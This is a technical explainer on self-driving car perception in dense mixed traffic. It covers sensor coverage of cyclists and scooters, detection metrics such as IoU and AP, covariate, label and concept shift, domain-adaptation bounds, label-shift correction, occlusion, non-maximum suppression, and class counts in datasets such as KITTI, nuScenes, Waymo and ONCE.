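# How self-driving perception copes with dense mixed traffic: distribution shift, cyclists, scooters and narrow streets

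## Background: how a car detects road users and what changes in dense traffic

A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor readings into a description of what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving. Almost all of this now relies on machine learning. Test cars record hours of traffic, people draw boxes around the road users in the recordings, and a model learns from these examples to draw boxes on new recordings. Cars dominate most of the recordings that researchers share, so a model that does well on a wide road full of cars may do badly in a dense street full of bicycles, e-scooters, cargo bikes and motorcycles. The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

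### From sensor readings to steering

The classical design is a chain of separate programs. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. A car might be driving at 30 km/h down a street with parked cars on both sides while a woman on a cargo bike rides 20 metres ahead. Just beyond her, an e-scooter rider is about to swing out around a delivery van.

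Cameras capture colour and sharp edges, which help tell a bicycle from a moped, but a flat image gives distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. The points are sparse, but they locate objects accurately. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives lidar's typical range as 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but it returns even fewer points than lidar and locates objects less precisely.

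Sparse points matter most for thin objects. The lidar behind nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, had 32 beams covering 40 degrees vertically. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 45 cm apart at 20 metres, so roughly four cross the woman on the cargo bike, and two do at 40 metres. Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar detector with a camera-only one. The lidar detector was better on cars and pedestrians but scored 1.1 out of 100 on bicycles, against 24.5 for the camera. Part of that gap came from training, because the camera model's developers had shown it rare classes more often, and both detectors are now old.

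Current driverless cars carry far more sensors. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its sixth-generation system (Waymo, 2024). It also says that short-range lidars measure distances at centimetre scale when the car is next to vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, who have no vehicle body around them (Waymo, 2026). Both descriptions are the company's own, and neither includes detection scores for any class of road user.

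The detector turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence score. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, in which a box is seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The class and score might be "cyclist, 0.81" for the cargo bike and "pedestrian, 0.34" for the half-hidden scooter rider. The class comes from a fixed list. The Waymo labels cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, so a detector trained on them has no e-scooter class to assign.

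One such list is a snapshot, and the car produces about ten a second. A tracker joins them up, so that the cyclist in this frame and the cyclist in the next count as one person with a speed. The baseline tracker that Sun and colleagues built works like this:

1. It discards detections with a class score below 0.2.
2. It pairs the remaining boxes with existing tracks by how much they overlap.
3. It updates each track's position, size and velocity, on the assumption that velocity stays constant between frames.
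4. It raises a track's score by the detection's confidence when it finds a match and lowers it by 0.3 when it finds none, within a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 3.

A well-established track can therefore go unmatched for ten frames, about a second, before its score reaches the floor, but a faint track can't last that long. If the detector picks up the scooter rider at 0.25 in every other frame, the score keeps rising by 0.25 and dropping back to zero, so it never builds up.

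Prediction uses the tracks to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of those forecasts, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers like this arrangement because they can trace a fault to one module. However, Kapse points out that errors carry through to later modules and that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. The planner therefore doesn't receive details such as a scooter rider's glance over the shoulder, even when the camera captures them.

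End-to-end driving models are a response to that loss. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole network together, so driving errors also correct the layers that process the images. By their account, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, from 2024, was the company's first system of this type. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and argues that such systems keep plenty of internal structure, all of it trained around the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design in which learned signals flow between the components, but the model still outputs explicit objects, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows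 it.

The design matters for cyclists mainly because it affects what outsiders can measure. Researchers can count missed riders when a system outputs boxes, but when it outputs only steering, they have to judge it by how the car drives. End-to-end models also still depend on data. Nebot and Berrio Perez are enthusiastic about these models but concede that a network trained to copy human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse. Developers then add simulated and hand-picked rare cases, but only tests on dense streets can show how well this works there.

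### Supervised and driverless systems

Whether a human must watch the road is a separate question from how the software is built. In a supervised system (level 2 on the usual scale of automation), a human must watch the road and remains responsible. The newest of these systems have names such as "FSD (Supervised)" or "L2++". The driver picks a destination and must be ready to take over at once, while the car steers, brakes and handles junctions. The driver also still looks out for hazards, which is part of driving, so Nebot and Berrio Perez's claim that the car performs 100% of the driving task seems generous.

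A driverless system (level 4) drives within set limits, such as a fixed service area, with no human ready to take over. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for such systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The related proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require virtual, track and road tests, and evidence that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

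This affects how to interpret crash records. If a supervised car misses a cyclist and the driver brakes in time, the failure doesn't appear in crash statistics. A driverless car has no driver to step in, so its crash record reflects the software's performance more closely, although a mistake can still go unrecorded if an alert cyclist swerves in time.

### How researchers score a detector

Scoring starts with a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area or volume they cover together:

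IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Benchmarks commonly require an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and bicycles. Small objects need the lower threshold because the same position error reduces their IoU more. For two boxes of the same size and width *w*, one shifted sideways by *s*, the IoU is (*w* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*). A sideways error of 30 cm leaves an IoU of 0.75 for a car 2.08 metres wide, which meets the threshold, but only 0.33 for a bicycle 60 cm wide, which does not. A 60 cm error leaves no overlap for the bicycle. Trackers that pair boxes by overlap have the same problem with narrow objects.

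For this reason Caesar and colleagues replaced overlap with the distance between box centres, and nuScenes averages its scores over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. That is fairer to bicycles, but it has a cost in a narrow street. A box 2 metres to the side of a real cyclist can put her on the pavement when she is in front of the car, and two of the four limits would still accept it. The benchmark also scores two-wheelers only within 40 metres and vehicles within 50, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out, so a published bicycle score carries no information about riders further off. (A two-wheeler here means a bicycle, cargo bike, e-scooter, moped or motorcycle, with its rider, though datasets draw the line differently.)

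Once each box is right or wrong, two ratios follow. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real road users that the detector found. With TP for correct boxes, FP for false alarms and FN for misses:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a street holds 20 cyclists and the detector reports 18 cyclist boxes, of which 15 are right and three are parked bicycles. Precision is 15/18, or 83%. Recall is 15/20, or 75%, because five riders went unreported. Both numbers depend on how confident a detection must be before the system acts on it, as this invented example shows:

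| Minimum confidence | Boxes reported | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 83% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 90% |

Average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade-off into one score from 0 to 100 for one class. For every level of recall *r* it takes the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher, and averages:

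AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

With only the three rows above, that gives 100 × (0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.75), or about 82. The last tenth of the recall scale adds nothing because the detector misses those two riders at all three settings. The mean over classes is mAP. It gives each class the same weight, so a detector can have a decent mAP and still score very low on bicycles.

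AP also weighs precision and recall evenly, even though a false alarm causes needless braking and a miss can cause a collision. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) makes this point and therefore reports recall at a fixed setting alongside mAP. Even recall measures safety only indirectly, since a rider the detector misses for one frame at 35 metres is in much less danger than one it misses for a full second at 8 metres.

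### What dense mixed traffic looks like

On a wide multi-lane road, most road users are cars. They keep to their lanes, travel in the same direction as their neighbours and leave at least a car's length in front, so a model can predict their movements mostly from the lane markings. In dense mixed traffic, pedestrians, bicycles, scooters, motorcycles, vans and cars share one strip of road, and scooters can ride through gaps too small for a car.

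*HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used drones to record dense mixed traffic at six busy sites in Taiwan. Its 17.5 hours of recordings cover about 65,400 road users, of whom 70% were vulnerable road users, compared with 11.5% in the paper's count for Waymo's data. Scooters outnumbered cars. Riders wove between vehicles, filtered to the front of queues and made hook turns, in which a rider turning across traffic first goes straight over the junction, then waits at the far corner for the next green light. Road users often negotiated right of way informally.

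Chen and colleagues measured closeness as time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed course. A car at 30 km/h approaching a cyclist from behind at 15 km/h closes the gap by about 4.2 metres every second, so at a distance of 8 metres the time to collision is 1.9 seconds. They classed encounters between different types of road user as high risk when the time to collision was under 2 seconds, and their sites had more of these than the two earlier drone datasets they compared. Two leading prediction models tested on their data made larger errors as traffic became more crowded, and two-wheelers were generally the hardest to predict.

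The 70% figure comes from sites chosen because they were busy, so it is not an estimate for an average street, even in Taiwan. A Dutch street has more bicycles and fewer scooters, and a London side street may have only a few riders but no room to pass them. The drones also filmed from at least 100 metres above the traffic, so the prediction models did not have to deal with the nearest rider hiding the next one, as every car must at bumper height.

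### Three kinds of distribution shift

The place or dataset a model was trained on is its source, and the one where researchers test it or companies use it is its target. Write *x* for the input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the right label. The source then has a joint distribution P(x, y), and the target has another. The usual classification splits that distribution into two factors and asks which one has moved. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, gives the standard definitions:

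| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Street example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | P(y given x) | A narrower road, with parked cars close on both sides |
| Label | P(y) | P(x given y) | Twenty times more cyclists |
| Concept | P(y given x) | P(x) | A street where the law forbids overtaking a cyclist |

A narrower road produces images that are new to the model, but it doesn't change what counts as a cyclist. What the model has learned is still true, though it may have trained on few images like these.

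Label shift is less intuitive because each cyclist looks the same as before. Suppose one road user in 100 is a cyclist in the source and one in five is a cyclist in the target. The detector gets a poor glimpse of a kind that a cyclist is ten times as likely to produce as any other road user. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is a cyclist is 9% in the source and 71% in the target. A detector calibrated to the source would still report about 0.09 in the target, so a system that ignores scores below 0.3 would discard all such glimpses, including the 71% that are cyclists.

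Under concept shift, the same input can have a different correct output. On a Belgian cycle street, drivers may not overtake cyclists, so a camera image that matches one from an ordinary street can require a different manoeuvre. The detector's box around the cyclist is still correct, and the error arises in planning. More images of the street will not teach a car this rule unless the data also show what drivers there are supposed to do. Detectors face concept shift when class definitions differ. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this kind of shift can occur where classes depend on a frame of reference, and a person on an e-scooter may be a pedestrian under one dataset's rules and a cyclist under another's. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any learning system, because no method can be robust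 to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

Real streets rarely fit one row of the table. A crowded European road is both narrower than a wide American one and has more cyclists. In its simple form, label shift also assumes that cyclists look the same in the source and the target, but this fails when riders travel in bunches and hide one another.

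## Theory: why a detector should do worse on crowded streets and rare road users

A detector can stay accurate when the data changes. One trained on wide suburban roads may find cyclists just as well in a narrow London street, provided it relies on features that look the same in both places. Learning theory sets a general limit on how much worse the detector can do, but the limit is very loose. Specific mechanisms of failure are more informative because each leads to a particular mistake that engineers can look for.

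### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. It covers a classifier *h* that answers yes or no, for example to whether a patch of an image shows a cyclist:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the share of wrong answers in the target.
- ε_S(h) is the share of wrong answers in the source.
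- d(S, T) is a distance between the inputs in the two places. Take two classifiers from the same family, such as two networks with the same architecture but different weights, and compare how often they disagree in the source and in the target. Half of d is the largest gap that any such pair produces.
- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family can reach.

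The distance is defined through disagreement because source data can't separate two classifiers that agree on that data. Suppose two networks disagree on 1% of patches from wide roads and on 30% of patches from crowded streets. One of them is wrong wherever they disagree, but the source data give little evidence of which. Half of d is then at least 0.29. If half of d is exactly 0.29, the source error is 2% and λ is 3%, the target error could be as high as 34%.

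The proof is short. Call the classifier that achieves λ *h\**.

1. If *h* is wrong on a target patch, either *h\** is wrong there too or the two disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most the target error of *h\** plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree in the target at most ½ d more often than in the source.
3. Whenever they disagree in the source, one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as their two source errors added together.

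Adding these up gives the result, since the two errors of *h\** sum to λ. The result is only an upper limit, so the network in the example might still have a target error of 2%. The theorem therefore allows a detector to do worse on crowded streets but doesn't imply that it will.

Researchers can estimate the distance without labelling anything in the target. Ben-David and colleagues mix examples from both places and train a classifier to tell where each one came from. If it gets a share *e* of them wrong, half the distance is roughly 1 − 2*e*. Guessing gives 0, and an error of 10% gives 0.8. A classifier that is always right gives 1, and the limit on the target error is then at least 100%, which rules nothing out. Two cities differ in their road markings, number plates and buildings, so a modern network would seldom confuse them. The limit becomes useless even if none of those differences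 affects how well a detector finds cyclists.

To certify a car, an engineer would have to put a trustworthy number on every term, and this is where the approach breaks down. Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds a further term:

4 √((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each place, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. With a D of 10 million, which is modest for a modern network, and a million examples from each place, this term alone comes to about 68, or an error of 6,800%. Reducing it to 0.1 would take around 900 billion examples from each place. λ can't be measured without labels from the target, and an engineer with enough of those could measure the detector's error there directly.

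Later versions of the theorem have similar trouble. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 such limits and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed every term. They then computed four of the limits on two easy tasks, sorting handwritten digits and spotting chest X-rays with no finding. In both tasks, labels kept their meaning and every target image could also have occurred in the source. In standard form, all four limits came out above 100%. Some dropped to informative values when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation. Even then, the guarantee applied to an average over many randomly varied networks, not to the single network that a car runs.

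Real streets don't meet the conditions of those tests. The best fully computable limit in the study grows with the largest ratio of an input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. That ratio was about 11 for the digits and X-rays, but it is infinite for a kind of vehicle that never occurs in the source. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) says that existing limits are loose and impossible to estimate because some inputs occur in only one of the two places. *ODD* (2025), a paper on predicting a model's performance after a shift, also concludes that the distance is usually too hard to estimate for this purpose.

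The theorem also doesn't match the task, because it applies to classifiers and a detector returns a set of boxes. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detectors that move between datasets, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) explain why results for classifiers don't carry over. AP depends on how all the boxes rank against each other, so it isn't an average of separate errors. The later stages of a detector also work on candidate boxes from the earlier stages, so retraining the model changes their inputs. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that detection needs new limits of its own.

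Even a tight limit on average error would not rule out a high error on cyclists. If one road user in 100 is a cyclist, a classifier that misses every cyclist and gets everything else right has an error of 1%. If the odds that a road user is a cyclist rise 21-fold, cyclists become 17.5% of road users and the classifier's error rises to 17.5%, although it handles each cyclist exactly as before.

### The same glimpse on a street with more cyclists

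A more realistic detector recognises cyclists but is unsure about some of them, and as the background section showed, it scores the doubtful ones too low where cyclists are more common. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. In the source,

p_source(x|y) = p_source(y|x) · p_source(x) / p_source(y)

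The same equation holds in the target with target probabilities. Under label shift cyclists look the same in both places, so p_source(x|y) equals p_target(x|y). Setting the two right-hand sides equal and solving for the target probability gives

p_target(y|x) = p_source(y|x) · [p_target(y) / p_source(y)] · [p_source(x) / p_target(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, which leaves

p_target(y|x) ∝ p_source(y|x) · p_target(y) / p_source(y)

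The correction multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the scores to add up to one.

Take a blurred object that the detector gives a 10% chance of being a cyclist. That is odds of 1 to 9. If the odds of meeting a cyclist are 21 times higher in the new city, a multiple that comes from the dataset counts in the next section, the right odds are 21 to 9, or 70%. The correction matters most for uncertain sightings:

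| Detector's score for "cyclist" | Right figure when the odds are 21 times higher |
|---|---|
| 2% | 30% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.5% |

A car that ignores any detection scored below 30% would therefore have to lower its threshold to 2% to apply the same standard in the new city. Scores for clearly visible cyclists hardly change, so the car mainly misses riders who are far away, in the dark or half-hidden.

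This fault may not show up in a benchmark result. When the choice is between "cyclist" and "not a cyclist", the correction raises every score without changing their order. AP depends only on that order, so the detector's AP in the new city is the same with or without the correction. But the correction makes a car with a fixed threshold of 30% react to the blurred object it would otherwise ignore.

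The formula requires the new class frequencies, which nobody may have counted. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the detector's own unlabelled output:

1. Start with the class frequencies from the source.
2. Correct every score from the new street with the formula.
3. Average the corrected scores to get new class frequencies.
4. Repeat the correction and the averaging until the frequencies settle.

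They tested this on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small network on an even mix, then tested it on sets in which one class made up only 10%. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when the true frequencies were used. In all the uneven test sets, it somewhat underestimated the change in class frequencies. If street data behaved the same way, a car new to a city with many cyclists would still slightly underestimate how common they are after the correction.

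The more serious obstacle is that the scores have to be accurate probabilities. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that the scores of modern neural networks are not. If objects that score 10% turn out to be cyclists only 3% of the time, the correction starts from 10% and gives 70% in the new city, when the right figure is 39%. Alexandari and colleagues found that the procedure works very well once developers calibrate the scores, adjusting them to match how often the network is right. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still treats overconfident scores as something to fix before estimating the new frequencies.

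Most of this work concerns whole images with one label each. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, for instance, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) raised accuracy on photographs of plant species by 3.4%. Unlike a plant, which looks much the same however common it is, a cyclist looks different in a crowd. *Undoing the Damage of Label Shift for Cross-domain Semantic Segmentation* (2022) applies the correction to labelling every pixel of an image, a task closer to driving. The method first trains the model so that each class produces similar internal features in both places, then adjusts for frequency. The correction on its own is best seen as a rough guide to the size of the error in crowded streets.

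### A cargo bike with no class to belong to

The correction also assumes that the target contains no new classes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists this among the conditions for estimating label shift. If cargo bikes never occur in the source data, the denominator of p_target(y)/p_source(y) is zero for that class, and a detector trained on that data has no "cargo bike" score to multiply by the ratio.

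What it does have is a closed label set, a fixed list of classes among which it must divide its confidence. Many classifiers do this with the softmax function, which turns a raw score *z* for each class into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here is an invented example for a cargo bike with a large box in front, seen by a detector with three classes of road user plus "background" for everything else:

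| Class | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.0 | 33% |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 7% |
| Cyclist | 2.2 | 40% |
| Background | 1.5 | 20% |

The class probabilities add up to 100% whatever the object is. If every raw score were 5 points lower because the object resembled nothing in the training data, the percentages would be the same. They measure how well each class fits compared with the others, so a reader can't tell from them whether any class fits well.

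With these figures, there is an 80% chance that some road user is there. But if the car reports a box only when a single class reaches 50%, it reports nothing, because the 80% is split between "cyclist" and "vehicle". Many newer detectors give each class its own yes-or-no score instead. Those scores needn't add up to 100%, so an unfamiliar object can score low in every class, and the detector drops it too.

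The harm from misclassifying an object depends on which class the detector assigns. Labeling a cargo bike a cyclist is mostly harmless because it moves like one, although a box sized for an ordinary bicycle may leave out the front container, where children often sit. If the detector labels it a vehicle, the prediction module may predict that it will keep to its lane like a car. The worst label is "background", because the tracker then has nothing to follow. Some cars have a separate module that marks any occupied space as an obstacle, whatever its class. This can stop the car from driving into a cargo bike, but it helps little in predicting where the bike will go.

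### Riders who hide and overlap one another

Crowding would cause errors even if every rider belonged to a familiar class and each class appeared as often as it did in training. Deshmukh and colleagues treat changes in density, object size and occlusion as a separate cause of error, which they call "contextual shift", alongside changes in appearance and class frequencies.

The simplest effect is occlusion, where one road user blocks the view of another. A rough model shows how quickly it grows. Scatter riders at random with a density of ρ per square metre, each blocking a strip *w* metres wide, and look at one rider *r* metres away. The chance of a clear line of sight to the middle of that rider is

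exp(−ρ · r · w)

With one rider per 100 square metres, a width of 0.6 metres and a distance of 20 metres, the chance of a clear view is 89%. At one rider per 10 square metres, as in a packed queue at a junction, it drops to 30%. These figures are only illustrative, because real riders bunch together and a roof-mounted sensor can see over some of them. Parked vans also block the view, which is covered in the section on narrow streets.

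A half-hidden rider is hard to classify, but the larger risk is that the detector never considers her at all. Many detectors work in two stages. The first proposes regions that might contain something, and the second classifies each region and adjusts its box. Deshmukh and colleagues write this as

P(y|x) = ∫ P(y|b, x) · P(b|x) db

where *b* stands for the proposed regions and *y* for the final output. If the first stage proposes no region for 30% of the riders in a crowd, recall can't exceed 70%, however good the second stage is. If the second stage then recognises 90% of those it receives, recall is 63%. Retraining only the second stage on crowded streets could raise that to 70% at most. Single-stage detectors have a similar weak point, because they start from a preset grid of candidate boxes or a set of learned starting guesses, and these too can fail to cover a rider.

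A detector can find a rider and then discard the rider's box at the last step, when it removes duplicates. Detectors usually produce several boxes for each object, and the traditional way to remove the extras is non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. On an open road, two heavily overlapping boxes almost always show the same cyclist, but in a crowd they may show two different cyclists, and the method can then delete a correct box.

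Suppose two cyclists ride ahead of the car, one almost directly behind the other. In the camera image each fills a box 60 pixels wide, and the boxes have the same height but sit 15 pixels apart. Their IoU is

(60 − 15) / (60 + 15) = 0.6

With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure deletes one cyclist's box, even if the detector gave both 95% confidence. For equal boxes of width *w* and a threshold *t*, this happens whenever the sideways distance between them is less than *w*(1 − *t*)/(1 + *t*). At 0.5 that is a third of the box's width, or 20 pixels here.

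Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the distance to about 11 pixels and keeps the second cyclist's box. But two boxes around a single cyclist, 12 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.67, so the detector would keep both and the car would react to a rider who doesn't exist. No fixed threshold is right for both cases, and one tuned on sparse traffic will tend to delete too many boxes in dense traffic. A milder variant, Soft-NMS, lowers an overlapping box's score instead of deleting the box. In its simplest form, it multiplies the score by one minus the IoU, so the second cyclist's score falls from 0.8 to 0.32 and may still be below the car's confidence threshold.

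This problem mainly affects boxes in camera images. Two riders can't occupy the same space, so their 3D boxes barely overlap if the detector has placed them correctly. Good lidar coverage therefore gives a car some protection, as long as the laser reaches both riders.

Some newer detectors avoid the step. The best known is DETR, which Facebook researchers introduced in 2020. It uses a fixed number of learned queries, each of which can return one object or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled road user with exactly one query and penalises the model if any other query reports the same road user. The model thus learns to avoid duplicates and needs no overlap rule, which could delete a second cyclist. YOLOv10, a fast camera detector from 2024, uses a similar one-to-one pairing. These designs remove the fixed threshold, but they still learn from data what a duplicate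 looks like. If two close boxes nearly always meant one cyclist in training, the model may report only one cyclist when there are two, and only a test on crowded scenes can show whether it does.

### Types of road user that nobody recorded

Streets also have a long tail of road users, many types that are each rare but together are common, such as a cargo bike with a rain cover, a rider towing a trailer, or a delivery scooter with a surfboard. No dataset contains them all, but researchers can estimate from the dataset alone how much of the traffic belongs to the missing types.

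The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after wartime work with Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls: after a number of draws, how likely is it that the next ball has a colour that hasn't come up yet? The estimate is

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

where *n* is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. If a dataset contains 100,000 road users and 300 types occur once each, about 0.3% of road users belong to types that it lacks.

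This estimate works because types seen once and types never seen are nearly equally rare. A type that makes up a share *p* of the traffic is absent from *n* observations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all types. The same type appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p for each type, which is almost 1 for a rare type.

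*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 100,000 observations, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.25 percentage points, so the 0.3% is accurate to at least an order of magnitude. The estimate requires independent observations, and driving data can easily violate that condition. A car that films one unusual cargo bike for five seconds at ten frames a second produces 50 labelled boxes of it. Anyone counting boxes would find almost no types that occur once and wrongly conclude that the dataset is complete, so the count has to be of individual road users.

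The 0.3% is a share of road users, so a car meets more road users of unseen types as traffic gets denser. On a quiet street with 50 road users, the expected number is 0.15, and the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or 14%. On a street with 300 road users, the expected number is 0.9 and the chance is 59%. The detector is no worse on any individual road user in dense traffic, but the car meets unseen types much more often per kilometre.

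One example is rarely enough to learn from. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to types with fewer than some minimum number of examples, and split a model's accuracy accordingly:

accuracy = (1 − B) · accuracy on well-covered types + B · accuracy on the rest

B is the share of use that falls on poorly covered types. If a model is 98% accurate on familiar types and 40% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 95.1% when B is 5%, which looks good. If B rises to 20%, overall accuracy falls to 86.4%, even though the model's accuracy on each group hasn't changed.

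Pal and colleagues put B at about 95% in data from wrist-worn motion sensors and in records of 275 hospital admissions, with a minimum of five examples. Those figures are of little use for streets because they depend heavily on how finely the types are divided. For instance, 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes will leave most codes with fewer than five cases. Driving data have the same problem. The unseen share is zero if the only types are "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", but it grows once cargo bikes and trailers count separately. A useful list would separate types that look or move differently enough to cause a detection error.

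The estimate stops working when the car moves to another city, because it applies only to further observations from the same traffic. Suppose one in a million road users in the source rides a cargo bike, and the dataset of 100,000 road users includes none of them. Cargo bikes add almost nothing to the true unseen share there, so 0.3% remains a fair estimate. In a city where one road user in 50 rides a cargo bike, they alone raise the unseen share to at least 2%. The source data can't reveal this increase, since f₁ and n are the same wherever the car goes next, and more driving in the source would hardly help.

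A small sample from the new city is much more useful. Engineers could record 1,000 road users there and count how many belong to types missing from the training data. If they find 25, then about 2.5% of the city's road users belong to unseen types, give or take one percentage point.

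## What the training data contain, and how detectors do on uncommon road users

Most public driving datasets contain few cyclists. Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023), in *MDT3D*, compared four that researchers often use to train lidar detectors, and worked out how many road users of each class have a label in an average scan:

| Dataset | Where | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Cars per cyclist |
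|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | about 20 |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 11 | 5.7 | 0.3 | about 40 |
| Waymo | United States | 29.8 (all vehicles) | 13.5 | 0.3 | about 100 |
| ONCE | Chinese cities | 19.8 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 3 |

KITTI's counts are low in every class because its labels cover only the view ahead of the car. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) reports 28,741 cars and 1,627 cyclists in 7,481 images, which agrees with the averages. KITTI dates from 2012, but *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes it as still by far the most widely used dataset in the field. An average nuScenes scan has about 35 boxes, including traffic cones, barriers and other objects, so cyclists make up roughly 0.9% of the dataset's annotations.

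The 21-fold increase in the theory section is the number of cyclists per scan in ONCE divided by the number in nuScenes or Waymo's data. Strictly, the correction for label shift needs the odds that a road user is a cyclist, which also depend on the number of other road users. Those odds in ONCE are about 17 times those in nuScenes and 38 times those in Waymo's data. A blurred object that scores 10% in the source data should therefore score about 65% in ONCE if the source is nuScenes, or 81% if it is Waymo's data, instead of 70%.

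The number of boxes also overstates how many different cyclists a detector has learned from. Waymo's dataset has about 60,000 cyclist boxes, from 200,000 labelled scans with an average of 0.3 cyclists each. If each rider stayed in view for ten seconds, at ten scans a second, those boxes would show only 600 people. ONCE has roughly 100,000 cyclist boxes in 16,000 labelled scans. All of these are research datasets. Companies also train on much larger private collections, but don't publish class counts for them.

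The datasets also differ in how much detail they contain on each cyclist. A cyclist's bounding box contains an average of 17 laser points in nuScenes, 72 in ONCE, 135 in KITTI and 163 in Waymo's data. A detector trained on nuScenes therefore has few cyclists to learn from and little information about each one.

One advantage of narrow streets is that other cars are closer to the lidar, so it records more points on each one. Soum-Fontez and colleagues give this as the reason a car's box contains 424 points in ONCE and 253 in KITTI, even though ONCE's lidar has 40 beams and KITTI's has 64. Cyclists don't show the same gain, possibly because the boxes in ONCE leave out the rider.

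### How datasets label a person on a bicycle

The average cyclist box is 1.7 metres high in KITTI and 1.3 metres in ONCE. According to Soum-Fontez and colleagues, KITTI's boxes include the rider and ONCE's cover only the bicycle. The average height in nuScenes is also 1.3 metres, but a mix of ridden and parked bicycles could produce the same average, so height alone doesn't show whether a dataset's boxes include the rider.

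A detector learns its training dataset's convention for drawing boxes, and can then lose points on another dataset for boxes that follow that convention. If the average cyclist boxes from KITTI (1.8 × 0.6 × 1.7 metres) and ONCE (2.1 × 0.8 × 1.3 metres) are on the same spot and face the same way, they share 1.40 cubic metres and together cover 2.62, which gives an IoU of 0.54. This is just above the usual cyclist threshold of 0.5, and a sideways error of 13 cm would bring it below.

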